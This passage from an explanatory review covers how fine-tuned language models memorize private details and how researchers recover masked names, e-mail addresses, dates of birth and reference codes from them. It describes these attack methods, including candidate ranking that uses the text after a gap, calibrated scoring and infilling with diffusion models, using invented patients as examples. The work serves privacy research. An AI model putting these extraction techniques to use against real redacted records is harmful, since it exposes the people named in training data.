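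Other recent tests withhold the entire source. *SpecRead* (2026), a benchmark of questions about hardware specifications, tested a small model, Ministral-3B, this way. The model got none of 10 questions right on one type of task and 3 of 10 on another, and it may have recalled or guessed those three answers. Low scores here are weak evidence that the model has stored nothing, because the test also removes the surrounding text that could prompt recall.

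Models can often guess the answers to questions about images they haven't seen. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about images without the images. On average the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy, and they often described the missing images. Leaked test questions may explain some of this, since mentioning the name of the dataset raised the scores. But the researchers also fine-tuned a text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions it beat every leading model they compared it with, and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out a year before the dataset, so it is unlikely to have stored the test answers and must have relied mainly on patterns in the questions. A removed-answer test on a current model would be close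 to meaningless without a control for this kind of guessing.

In the same study, GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they asked the question as if the image were there. If the same is true of recalling stored details, a tester who tells the model that an answer has been removed may get fewer of those details.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looked for overlap between test questions and training data by searching the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. For 13.8% of them, the search results contained a large part of the question's wording together with the correct answer. Any model trained on recent web pages could have had this text in its training data.

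A more direct method is to show a model the original wording of a test item among slightly altered copies and ask which is the original. In *CresOWLve* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles that need real-world knowledge, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A model might succeed partly because the altered copies read less naturally. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) controlled for this by including unpublished texts. GPT-6 Luna picked the original 26.1% of the time for published descriptions of places and 26.0% for unpublished ones, so there was no sign that it had memorized the published descriptions. This test was demanding because the altered copies differed only in tiny details, such as the fifth decimal place of a coordinate. Both quizzes include the original text in the query, so success shows that a model recognises a text, but not that it could supply a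 missing part.

No one appears to have published a repeat of Pinto and colleagues' experiment on scanned documents using a current model. The nearest recent work on page images addresses a different question. In *Reading or Guessing?* (2026), Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues altered characters in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic pages. All five image-reading language models they tested strayed further from the altered text than traditional text-recognition software did. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) suggests that such models silently correct text based on their general knowledge of language. A replaced-answer test on page images would have to distinguish these corrections from recall of a particular page.

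Privacy research on document models has meanwhile turned to whether a given document was in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues test this by briefly training the model further on questions about the document and measuring how far its weights move before it answers correctly. The distance tends to be shorter for documents the model has already trained on. Their method beat earlier ones on three document models, but it requires a complete document with known answers. It can show that a company's invoice was in the training data, but not whether the model would fill in a name missing from that invoice.

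The counts of 63 and about 94 therefore come from 2022 and 2023 models, and it is hard to say whether they would be higher or lower today. Current models recognize small print better and have more general knowledge, strengths that accompanied less recall in PaLI-3. But current models are also much larger, and in the T5 experiments larger models recalled more. Settling the question would require fine-tuning a current model twice, once with the test answers and once without. The evidence from plain text is more recent. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), for instance, reports extracting personal identifiers from fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

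## Can a model fill in names and dates masked in a record?

Courts, hospitals and companies sometimes release records with the names, dates and addresses blanked out. If someone has trained a language model on the originals, anyone with the redacted copy can try to make the model fill in the blanks. This applies the removed-answer test to ordinary text. Lukas and colleagues defined three versions of it, which differ in what the tester has besides the model.

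- In extraction, the tester has nothing else. The aim is to get as many personal identifiers out of the model as possible, whoever they belong to.
- In reconstruction, the tester has a sentence from the training data with its identifiers masked, and tries to recover one of them.
- In inference, the tester has the masked sentence and a list of candidates that includes the right one.

Suppose a model trained on the clinic letters writes "Tessa Varndell" in a page of random output. That counts as extraction. It suggests that she is in the hospital's records, but doesn't show which letter is about her. Reconstruction would connect her name to a particular letter. Inference means choosing the right name from a list of candidates, as when a receptionist with the clinic's appointment list wants to know which of 100 patients a redacted letter describes. In all three tasks, the tester can see the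 probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens.

### How the text after the gap helps

Take an invented sentence from a patient's file:

> Last week ____ asked the clinic to post the results to the lighthouse at Carrow Point.

Most language models write from left to right, so a tester who simply asks for a continuation can use only the words "Last week", which could come before anyone's name. The lighthouse is far more informative, but it comes after the gap. Lukas and colleagues got round this by inserting candidate names one at a time and scoring the whole sentence. The probability of the sentence with a candidate in place is

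P(before) × P(name | before) × P(after | before, name).

The first factor is the same for every candidate, so only the other two affect the ranking. Here they are with invented values:

| Candidate | P(name given the text before) | P(text after given the name) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Smith | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Owen Pask | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Tessa Varndell | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹³ |

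Tessa Varndell is the least likely name after "Last week", but the model trained on a sentence containing both her name and the lighthouse, so her name makes the rest of the sentence much more likely. She ranks first by a factor of 100. The researchers ranked the names by perplexity, from lowest to highest. Perplexity averages the log probability over the tokens, so a long name isn't ranked lower just because of its length.

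The text after a gap can also contain ordinary cues, such as a "her" that makes a woman's name more likely. This is one reason Lukas and colleagues discarded names that the base model also predicted.

In reconstruction, the tester has no list of names, so the researchers had the fine-tuned model continue the text before the gap to generate 64 candidates. If the sentence had other gaps, they first filled those with a public model.

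### Results on GPT-2

These experiments are old, since GPT-2 dates from 2019, but later studies build on them. The court data came from cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Each record held one numbered fact from a case and was about 88 tokens long. The e-mails came from Enron and averaged about 346 tokens. The third dataset was Yelp reviews of health-care businesses, such as dentists and psychologists. The table gives results for names from GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights.

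| Task | Court cases | E-mails | Health reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: share of all names found | 23.0% | 7.2% | 13.6% |
| Reconstruction from the text before the gap | 5.8% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Reconstruction from the text on both sides | 18.3% | 12.7% | 1.7% |
| Inference from 100 candidates | 70.1% | 50.5% | 28.3% |
| Inference from 500 candidates | 51.0% | 34.1% | 15.6% |

Using the text after the gap helped most with e-mails, where it raised the success rate about sevenfold. E-mails usually begin with a greeting to the recipient, so little or no text comes before the name.

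The extraction figures aren't comparable with the others, because a name counts if it appears anywhere in about 15,000 generated passages. That is why the model could reveal 13.6% of the names in the health reviews but put the right name in the right gap only 1.7% of the time. Extraction also produces many false names. In the court data, only about 30% of the names the model generated came from the training set.

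Reconstruction mostly failed because the right name was not among the 64 candidates. In the e-mails, when the name was among them, the model ranked it first about 70% of the time. Inference includes the right name among the candidates, so it is a better measure of how much the model has stored. Picking at random from 100 candidates would succeed 1% of the time.

Better ways of finding candidates have since raised the success rate. *R.R* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models by having each one write out the masked text several times with the gaps filled in, so that it could use the text on both sides of a gap to propose candidates. The researchers then ranked the candidates partly by how much fine-tuning had raised their probability. With Llama 3.1 8B, the top-ranked candidate was right for 25.7% of masked details in the court cases and 33.3% in the e-mails. A method that proposed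 candidates from only the text before the gap and ranked them by perplexity was right for 13.2% and 19.1%. Asking the model directly for the missing detail did worst, at 6.1% and 2.6%, which the researchers attributed to safety training that makes models refuse such requests.

However, the court cases and Enron e-mails are public, so a recent base model may have trained on them before fine-tuning. A correct answer might then come from that earlier training rather than the fine-tuning.

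### Medical and legal conversations with invented people

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, avoided this problem by using invented identities. They took real medical and legal questions and replies from Reddit and gave each questioner a made-up identity that fitted the post. Another language model then extended each exchange into a longer conversation in which the assistant needs personal details, such as to find a nearby hospital, draft an e-mail to a doctor or prepare a court filing.

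In such a conversation, Tessa Varndell might ask about her inhaler and then ask for help with an e-mail to Dr Hallam. The assistant's draft would include her date of birth and e-mail address, so these details would be part of the training target, which the model learns to reproduce. Each person appears in fewer than three conversations on average.

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Furukawa and Oprea kept the version with the lowest loss on separate validation conversations, which came after five passes through the data. They then tried to recover each person's city, e-mail address and date of birth from varying amounts of information, ranging from only the name to the redacted record. The redacted record was in practice the assistant's reply up to the gap, with other personal details removed. They did not use the text after the gap, so these results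 may understate what someone with the whole redacted conversation could recover.

#### Searching whole answers

Greedy decoding can miss a stored detail whose first token is unlikely, and so can a search that keeps several beginnings but drops the least likely as it goes. Suppose the model gives "San" a probability of 0.20 as the start of a city and "Tul" only 0.05. The 0.20 is split among San Diego, San Jose, San Antonio and others, none of which gets more than 0.04. "Tul" almost always continues to Tulsa, so Tulsa has a probability of about 0.0475. A search that drops "Tul" after the first token will miss Tulsa, the most likely of these names. Furukawa and Oprea's method keeps more beginnings and compares complete answers.

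It also corrects for answers that are common everywhere. A model may rank Chicago highly for anybody, because Chicago appears so often in text. The researchers therefore scored each candidate c twice with the same fine-tuned model, once with a query about the person and once with a query that asks for a city in general:

score(c) = log P(c | query about the person) − log P(c | general query).

If Chicago has a probability of 0.06 with the person's name and 0.08 without it, its score is slightly negative. If Tulsa has a probability of 0.0475 with the name and 0.005 without it, its score is about 2.25 using natural logarithms, so it moves ahead of Chicago. The ratio that Tiwari and colleagues use to separate memorization from stock phrases is based on the same idea. Furukawa and Oprea didn't apply the correction to e-mail addresses, because a likely address depends so much on its owner's name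 that a general query gives no useful comparison.

In the name-only test on the medical data, this approach put the right city among its first 50 guesses for 15.74% of people, compared with 8.60% for the better of two standard methods. For e-mail addresses, the figures were 15.85% and 10.07%. Nearly all of this gain must come from the wider search, because the correction for common answers reorders only the top 10 cities or top 20 dates and so can't change whether the right one is in the first 50.

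#### What the model recovered

The next table shows the share of people in the medical data whose masked detail was among the first 50 guesses. Furukawa and Oprea excluded New York and Los Angeles from the city test because the base model suggested them for almost everyone.

| What the tester knows besides the name | City, base model | City, fine-tuned | E-mail, fine-tuned | Date of birth, fine-tuned |
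|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.08% | 15.74% | 15.85% | 0.19% |
| The style of the records | 7.58% | 22.30% | 21.10% | 0.19% |
| Age, sex and similar background | 12.39% | 20.85% | 21.10% | 1.46% |
| A few keywords about the symptoms | 12.22% | 19.79% | 21.02% | 0.35% |
| A short summary of the symptoms | 12.06% | 20.00% | 20.73% | 0.44% |
| The redacted record | 8.03% | 22.63% | 20.78% | 2.56% |

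Fine-tuning raised the success rate for cities by 4.66 percentage points when the model was given only the name, and by 14.60 points when it was given the redacted record. For e-mail addresses, the base model scored 7.88% with only the name and 8.97% with the redacted record, and fine-tuning raised these rates by 7.97 and 11.81 points. The base model found no dates of birth in either test.

The most surprising result is in the second row, where the query imitated the style of the training conversations but described a generic complaint, such as a headache, instead of the person's own. This query worked about as well as the redacted record for both cities and e-mail addresses. A stranger who knows what sort of data a company trained on may therefore need little more than a name to recover these details. In the tests on scanned documents, too, knowing the wording of the training question helped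 more than having an exact copy of the page.

Allowing fifty guesses makes the test lenient, because a list of 50 cities that includes the right one is of little use to someone who can't check them. Given only the name, the model correctly guessed 2.48% of cities, 4.64% of e-mail addresses and 0.10% of dates of birth within five guesses.

In the legal conversations, given a short summary of the person's dispute, the fine-tuned model had the right city in its first 50 guesses 35.94% of the time, compared with about 31.5% for the base model. The fine-tuned model scored far higher here than in the medical data, but the cities in the legal data were less varied, so the comparison with the base model better shows how much fine-tuning helped.

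Furukawa and Oprea subtract the base model's score and treat the remaining success as evidence of memorization. Some of that success could still come from guessing, because the base model has not learned the patterns of this dataset. The researchers generated the e-mail addresses with a program that varied each person's name and often added digits or letters, and a model can learn these patterns during fine-tuning. They report no control model fine-tuned on everyone else's conversations, so the increases of 7.97 and 11.81 points are best read as upper estimates of how much recall of e-mail addresses improved these searches.

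The base model can also score poorly for reasons unrelated to privacy. When Furukawa and Oprea repeated the test on an instruction-trained version of Qwen, the model before fine-tuning sometimes failed to produce enough valid city names from a query containing only a person's name. This lowered its score and made the increase from fine-tuning look larger.

Larger models in the same family gained more from fine-tuning. With a summary of the symptoms and five guesses, the success rate for e-mail addresses fell by 0.61 points after fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but rose by 4.78 points in the 7-billion version and 13.84 points in the 14-billion version. Fine-tuning also raised the success rate in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model that the researchers fine-tuned through Google's public interface. Knowing only the name, they found 13.18% of e-mail addresses within 50 guesses,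 up from 5.45% before fine-tuning. For cities, the rate rose from 2.91% to 8.09%. They had to use a weaker form of their method because the interface returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

### Why dates of birth are hard to recover

A name is almost no help in guessing a date of birth. E-mail addresses and cities are easier to guess, because an address often contains part of its owner's name and many people live in the same few cities. If the people in the dataset were aged 18 to 80, there would be about 23,000 possible dates of birth, and 50 random guesses would include the right one about 0.2% of the time. The name-only result of 0.19% is no better than random guessing.

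The 2.56% success rate with the redacted record is well above chance, but cues such as an age mentioned in the redacted reply could account for some of the correct dates. Knowing a person's exact age on a known day leaves only about 365 possible birth dates, so 50 random guesses would include the right one nearly 14% of the time. However, the model made poor use of this information, succeeding only 1.46% of the time when told the person's age and background.

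The medical conversations also gave the model fewer chances to learn dates of birth. The date comes up only when the assistant edits or drafts an e-mail to a doctor, while the e-mail address also appears in insurance claims and the city also appears in searches for hospitals and pharmacies. The test is also strict, because one wrong digit makes the whole date wrong.

Models can still store numbers, as the bank experiment showed with its four-digit codes. A model may also have partly stored a date even if the date isn't among its first 50 guesses.

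### Models that read both sides of a gap

Some models, such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, can use the text after a gap directly because they learn to predict hidden words from the words on either side. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, trained BERT on MIMIC-III, a large collection of hospital records, and tried to recover patients' names and the conditions that went with them. Simple methods of querying the model recovered nothing meaningful, even though BERT's training is almost exactly the reconstruction task. Two later studies of BERT also failed to extract personal details reliably.

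Those results are hard to extend to the models of 2026, which are far larger. The modern relatives of BERT are diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over a series of steps, in any order. In training, the software hides a random fraction t of the tokens in a passage and the model predicts them from the rest. The loss is

L = −E[(1/t) Σ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | the tokens still visible)],

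where E is an average over random choices of what to hide, and mᵢ is 1 if token i is hidden and 0 otherwise. Dividing by t stops passages with many blanks from dominating. Over repeated training, each detail in a record takes its turn as the target, often with much of the surrounding text in view.

The first comparison with left-to-right models suggested that diffusion models leak less. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, trained one model of each type with 1.1 billion weights on the same text, then fine-tuned both on Enron e-mails. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an e-mail address and up to 10,000 attempts to produce the exact address. The left-to-right model had at least an even chance of succeeding in 213 of 3,000 cases, compared with 16 for the diffusion model.

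The number of steps mattered a lot. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion weights, reached the same level for 9 addresses when it filled every blank at once and for 179 when it filled them one token at a time. With more steps, correct tokens filled in earlier become context for later ones. Luo and colleagues proved that if extra correct context never makes a token harder to recover, then filling fewer tokens per step, in a fixed order, never lowers the probability of exact recall.

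But this comparison gave the diffusion models only the text before the gap. Wang and Asokan (2026) argue in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* that this hides much of the risk, because someone with a redacted record would also have the text after the gap. They fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and a left-to-right model of similar size, LLaMA-2-7B, on 10,000 Enron messages. The table shows the share of e-mail addresses that each model recovered exactly.

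| Method | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text before the gap | 16.3% | 2.9% | 35.9% |
| Draw 16 candidates from the text before, then rank them using the text after | 23.4% | 4.7% | 49.9% |
| Fill the gap directly from both sides | 40.5% | 10.8% | not possible |

Filling the gap directly more than doubled LLaDA's success rate, but LLaMA still did better than LLaDA when the researchers ranked LLaMA's candidates in much the same way as Lukas and colleagues had. Diffusion models therefore leak more than the earlier comparison suggested, but this experiment doesn't show that they leak more than left-to-right models. The diffusion models LLaDA and Dream also recovered 28.9% and 35.8% of phone numbers, respectively, when given the text on both sides of each number.

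Before fine-tuning, LLaDA recovered 1.4% of the e-mail addresses and 0.3% of the phone numbers. Wang and Asokan take the increase after fine-tuning as confirmation that the model was recalling training text. This inference is stronger for phone numbers than for e-mail addresses, because fine-tuning also teaches a model how Enron formed addresses from employees' names. The researchers also tested LLaDA on messages left out of its training, and recovered at most 0.12% of e-mail addresses and 0.16% of phone numbers. But those tests hid half of each 100-token excerpt, while the 40.5% comes from excerpts missing only the detail itself, which left the model many more cues.

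The test also revealed the length of each answer, because the diffusion models received one blank for each missing token. A black bar over a name in a released document does not show how many tokens the name contains, so someone working from a real redacted record would have to try several lengths.

Diffusion models can also recover a user's request from the reply. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned the same two models on 10,000 pairs of user requests and replies, then tested them on pairs in which both parts were short. Given only the reply, LLaDA reproduced the request word for word in 3.36% of cases and Dream in 1.78%. The training loss covered the requests as well as the replies, whereas ordinary fine-tuning does not train a model to reproduce its input.

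## Why does training make a model store a detail?

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, so the model tends to store a detail when it has no easier way to predict it. When the hospital trains a model to turn a doctor's rough notes into finished letters, the notes are the input and the letter to Dr Hallam, with the reference TV-1203-6841, is the target. The loss on the last four digits depends on whether the notes also contain them.

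If the notes contain the digits, the model can copy them. Suppose copying gives each correct digit a probability of 0.99. The loss is then −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, per digit and 0.04 for all four. If the notes leave the reference out, a model that hasn't stored the digits can't do better on average than giving each a probability of 0.1, because the hospital picked them at random. The loss is then −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, per digit and 9.21 for all four. To reduce this loss, the model has to link 6841 to something else in the example, such as Tessa Varndell's name or the date of her visit, because learning the hospital's format or better English doesn't help it predict random digits.

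The same numbers determine how hard each training step pushes. The network gives every possible next token a score z and converts the scores into probabilities p. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is

∂L/∂z = p − 1 for the correct token, and p for any other token.

The slope for the correct digit is only −0.01 when the model copies it with a probability of 0.99, but −0.9, or 90 times as steep, when the model is guessing. The steep slope recurs each time the letter comes up in training, until the model has stored enough to predict the digits.

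Copying also has an advantage over memorizing because pretrained models can already do it well. Schwarzschild and colleagues put 256 new four-digit codes in the input of two small Qwen models before fine-tuning them, and both models reproduced every code. One copying rule also works for every patient, whereas memorizing requires the model to store each patient's digits separately. The researchers suggest that a model starting from random weights might memorize even visible codes, because it could not yet copy.

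In the loss formula, the model predicts each target token from the input and the target tokens before it. If the finished letter prints the reference twice, only the first is hard to predict, because the model can copy the second from the first.

Putting the code in the input notes removes the pressure to store it only if the loss excludes the input. In pretraining, and in some fine-tuning, the loss covers the whole text. The model then has to predict the four digits where they first appear in the notes, and it can't infer them from the earlier text.

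### Training with the code visible or redacted

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this explanation in the bank experiment. The target contained the customer's code in every run, but the training input included it only in some runs. The researchers always hid the code when they measured exposure.

With redacted codes, median exposure was 3.95 after 4 appearances per customer and 8.90 after 8, and it reached its maximum at 16. With visible codes, it stayed near chance throughout. The training was also useful, since fine-tuning on ordinary bank questions raised the model's accuracy from 56.1% to 93.1%.

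The researchers repeated the comparison with questions about financial tables and with screenshots. In the screenshot task, a model learns to find buttons and text fields. The planted examples instead asked it to type a reference code, such as PRJ-TQW7-2KMP, that was either visible or masked in the screenshot.

| Task and model | Median exposure, visible codes | Median exposure, redacted codes | Maximum |
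|---|---|---|---|
| Bank questions, GPT-OSS-20B | 1.18 after 64 appearances | 13.29 after 16 | 13.29 |
| Financial tables, Qwen3-14B | 0.87 after 512 appearances | 13.29 after 32 | 13.29 |
| Screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.39 after 128 appearances | 14.29 after 4 | 14.29 |

When each visible code appeared 512 times in the financial test, the planted examples made up 62% of the training data, but the model still learned almost nothing about which code belonged to which example. The tasks used different training settings and sets of candidate codes, so the number of appearances needed to reach the maximum isn't comparable between them, and screenshots are not necessarily riskier than text.

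Three other image-reading models gave the same result. When trained with the codes redacted, they reached the maximum median exposure after 4, 8 and 16 appearances. When the codes were visible in training, median exposure stayed between 1.13 and 1.47 for all four models, even after 128 appearances. None of the models produced any of these codes when the researchers masked them.

Replacing the code confirmed that the models were copying. The bank and financial models gave the new code every time. The screenshot models gave it in 65% to 93% of cases after 128 appearances. They never gave the code from training, so their errors seem to come from trouble reading or typing an unfamiliar code.

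Each extra appearance replaced an ordinary training example, but the loss of ordinary training can't explain the gap, because the visible and redacted versions replaced the same number of examples. The models could still have stored a few codes without much effect on the median. Across the screenshot models trained with 1 to 16 visible appearances, the true code ranked first in 2 of 4,320 tests, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. These tests reuse the same 72 codes many times, so the excess may mean little, but it is a reason not to treat a visible code as perfectly safe. Schwarzschild and colleagues also warn against reading the low scores as a privacy guarantee.

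### Codes that the model can see but not easily read

A detail can be hard to work out even when the input fully determines it. Schwarzschild and colleagues created such cases by writing the codes in other forms. They wrote some in binary, so that 6841 becomes 01101010111001. They wrote others as fruit, with apple for 0, banana for 1 and so on up to mango for 9. In the harder "chained" version, each digit after the first is replaced by the last digit of its sum with the original digit before it. The digits 6, 8, 4, 1 become 6, 4, 2, 5, or "grape elderberry cherry fig".

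The screenshots used a longer list of fruit that covered letters as well as digits, and the instructions included the decoding rules. The table gives median exposure after four appearances, with the code hidden during the test.

| Code in the training screenshot | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| One fruit per character | 1.53 | 1.73 | 1.78 | 1.32 |
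| Binary | 2.56 | 6.24 | 6.21 | 1.35 |
| Chained fruit | 2.23 | 6.87 | 5.36 | 1.35 |
| Redacted | 8.01 | 14.29 | 14.29 | 2.21 |

In every model, the trace left by the encoded codes falls between those left by the plain and redacted ones. The models were best at decoding the simple fruit code, which left the weakest trace of the three encodings. The differences are small for the largest model, but the researchers trained it with a much lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller.

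Two changes that are easy to decode separately can also be hard to decode together. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's median exposure stayed below 2 when the screenshot showed the code with its characters reversed within blocks, and was 3.05 when each letter and digit was shifted four places. Combining the two changes raised the median exposure to as much as 8.76. The researchers don't have a single measure of how hard a code is to decode, so these results support the general explanation but don't provide a formula for the risk.

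In a separate experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained two small Qwen models to polish badly written e-mails, with the sender's code encoded in the input and no explanation of the encoding. After 64 appearances, both models gave all 64 training codes correctly when they received the encoded versions. But when given 256 new codes in encoded form, they got none right from binary and only four or five from chained fruit. The models had mostly memorized which code went with which encoded string, though they had learned a little of the general rule, since they usually got the first digit right.

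As with the binary screenshots, neither model produced any of the binary codes once the researchers removed the encoded string, even when each code had appeared 512 times in training. Presumably the string predicted the code so well that also linking the code to the sender's name would have reduced the loss only slightly. A barcode on a scanned letter could have the same effect. A model that can't decode barcodes might learn that a particular pattern of stripes goes with the number 6841, and someone with a copy of the letter might recover the number only if the barcode is still on it.

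Blurred print is a more common case, and it probably explains why recall rose so sharply when Pinto and colleagues trained Donut on low-resolution pages. Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the difficulty more precisely, but the Donut experiment shows the same effect with real questions and answers.

Text records can create the redacted condition by accident. A doctor's notes may leave out the hospital reference because a secretary adds it to the letter later. Or a hospital may remove references from the notes to protect patients but forget to remove them from the finished letters. Redacting only the notes would be worse for privacy than redacting nothing, because the model could no longer copy the references from the notes and would have to store them to predict the letters.

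### Names that appear only in the input

If a model stores only what it has to predict, names that appear in the input and never in the target should be fairly safe. Szep and colleagues, in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied this situation and concluded that such names can leak. They used three datasets:

- about 30,000 invented financial documents in seven languages, which the model sorted by type
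- about 2,550 German pathology reports, from which it extracted five facts about a tumour
- 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, from which it wrote a plan for follow-up care

The medical records are private documents from a hospital in Munich. The researchers masked names and other identifiers in the follow-up plans so that the model would not learn any from these targets.

The main measurement was a prefix test, in which the model receives the 50 tokens before a name and continues the text. An "enhanced" version also supplies the first letter of the name. The table gives the results for the discharge summaries under greedy decoding, before and after fine-tuning. The last column counts each distinct name once.

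| Model | Names recovered, text before only | Names recovered, first letter added | Different names, first letter added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 → 1 | 25 → 91 | 15 → 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 → 6 | 40 → 57 | 22 → 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 → 8 | 83 → 48 | 41 → 29 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4 → 3 | 16 → 21 | 9 → 12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 → 19 | 38 → 24 | 24 → 15 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 → 40 | 90 → 70 | 44 → 36 |
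| Qwen3 1.7B | 3 → 7 | 15 → 47 | 12 → 19 |

The base models had almost certainly never seen these records, so they serve as a rough control. For Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning did not increase the number of names recovered in the ordinary test. In the enhanced test, it raised the number from 25 to 91, but the number of different names stayed at 15, so the fine-tuned model was giving a few names more often, about six times each on average.

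Even the figure of 91 is unusual. The researchers fine-tuned this model five times with different random seeds, and the other four runs each recovered 29 to 36 names, of which 12 to 15 were distinct. The enhanced count rose in the four smallest of the seven models and fell in the three largest.

Results for other details in the discharge summaries support the same conclusion. Across all types of identifier, the ordinary test recovered 0.93% from the base Llama 3.2 1B and 0.60% after fine-tuning. Most of the fall came from postcodes, where the number recovered dropped from 775 to 30. The base model seems to have guessed common postcodes, and fine-tuning changed its writing style.

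The study's other evidence for memorization is that fine-tuning raised the probability the model assigned to the names in the discharge summaries. But that probability would also rise if the model had only learned how these letters are written, for example that a doctor's title usually comes before a German surname. Comparing these names with names from letters left out of training would have separated the two explanations.

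In the invented financial documents, the ordinary test recovered 3,402 names before fine-tuning and 3,601 after, though the number of distinct names fell slightly. Some of the names were placeholders such as "John Doe". In the pathology reports, the test recovered no names before or after fine-tuning.

Whether these results bear on the copying explanation depends on whether the loss covered the input, which Szep and colleagues don't report. They name their training software, Hugging Face's SFTTrainer, but give neither its version nor their data format. According to the documentation for version 0.20, *SFT Trainer*, the loss by default covers only the completion if each example has a separate prompt and completion, but covers all the text if each example is one continuous text. Szep and colleagues say they masked names in the follow-up plans to "prevent direct training on sensitive information",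 which suggests that they meant to exclude the input from the loss but doesn't show how they set the software.

If the loss covered only the target, the two studies mostly agree. Names in the input can still influence the weights, because the model uses the input to predict the target and training adjusts how it does so. But training doesn't reward the model for reproducing those names, and the ordinary prefix test showed almost no increase. The small rise in the enhanced test might be a weak form of leakage that Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't study, since their codes always appeared in the target.

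If the loss covered the whole text, the model was trained to predict the names, so the study provides little evidence about details that appear only in the input. It would then be surprising that the model recalled so few names, although Szep and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how much it could store. Either way, their study does not show that a model readily stores details it never has to predict. Testing that directly would require fine-tuning two models on the same records, one with the input included in the loss and one without, and comparing both with a control model.

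### Why accurate training can require memorization

Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that the most accurate training methods can't avoid memorizing some rare examples, so storing a detail from a single record isn't necessarily a flaw that better training would remove. The argument starts from the fact that many kinds of data have a long tail, with a few common types of case and a great many rare ones.

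Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 letters to predict which clinic should see each patient. Of these, 2,000 each describe a rare condition that appears in no other letter. General patterns don't help with these conditions, so the model can learn the right clinic for each only from its one example. If each condition turns up in about 1 in 10,000 future letters, the 2,000 conditions together account for 20% of future letters. If training treated the single examples as noise, the model could send up to a fifth of new patients to the wrong clinic.

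In Feldman's simplest model, the expected extra error is at least

k × τ,

where k is the number of one-off training examples that the model gets wrong and τ is the average share of future cases that resemble a given one-off example. Here that is 2,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.2. Each rare case matters very little, but the total can be large because there are so many.

Some one-off examples will be useless, such as a letter filed under the wrong clinic. Training usually can't separate these from rare but genuine cases, because each appears only once. If enough of the one-off examples are genuine, it is best to fit them all, including the mistakes. Feldman and Zhang later found evidence for the argument in image-recognition networks, where memorized training images improved accuracy on similar test images.

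The argument applies to some private details, because storing them improves the model's accuracy on future letters. For example, if the hospital's model stores that Dr Hallam is Tessa Varndell's family doctor, it can address her next letter correctly even if the notes leave out the doctor's name.

It doesn't apply to the digits 6841, because the hospital picks new random digits for every visit. Knowing them won't help the model predict any other patient's letter, or even the next letter about Tessa Varndell. For this detail τ is zero, so forgetting it wouldn't make the model worse on new letters. The bank experiment, where the codes were unrelated to what the customer was asking, is consistent with this. Models trained with visible and redacted codes differed enormously in how many codes they stored, but accuracy on new bank questions stayed between 91.3% and 93.9% in all the fine-tuned models.

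The model stores such digits anyway because every correct prediction on the training letters lowers the training loss, even one that will never be useful again. Feldman's argument explains why a training method can't ignore everything that appears only once. It doesn't show that an accurate model has to keep arbitrary secrets, and a method that could identify those secrets in advance could leave them out without losing accuracy.

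Feldman's argument is also about getting a label right when the model sees the whole example, which is different from filling in a detail that someone has removed. The need to memorize also depends on what other information the model has. If it already learned about a rare condition in pretraining, or the input contains the answer, storing that training example helps less. This may be one reason PaLI-3 recalled so little.

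Developers often try to prevent memorization by stopping training when the loss on validation examples stops falling. But Roth (2026) notes in *TRAP* that this helps least with rare, hard-to-predict details in otherwise predictable text. In the clinic letter example, the validation letters are about other patients, so storing 6841 doesn't improve the predictions for them. The four digits are also a small part of the letter, which has perhaps 60 tokens. The validation loss can keep falling while the model improves on the other 56, and training continues to store the digits in the weights.

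## Where in the network is the detail held?

Training stores digits such as 6841 by slightly changing many weights, so nobody can find the number by reading the weights. Researchers instead block or alter parts of the network and measure the effect on its output. They have mostly done this with famous facts, such as capital cities, and with long passages that occur many times in the training data. A reference number from a single clinic letter may be stored differently.

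### The parts of a transformer

The models in these studies are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Every token has a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and each layer adds two terms to it:

new vector = old vector + a + m

The term a comes from attention heads and m from a feed-forward layer. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

Attention heads are the only parts of the network that move information between tokens. Each head weights every token up to the current one according to how well its vector matches the current token's, then adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current token's vector. At "Varndell", for example, a head can bring in information from "Tessa".

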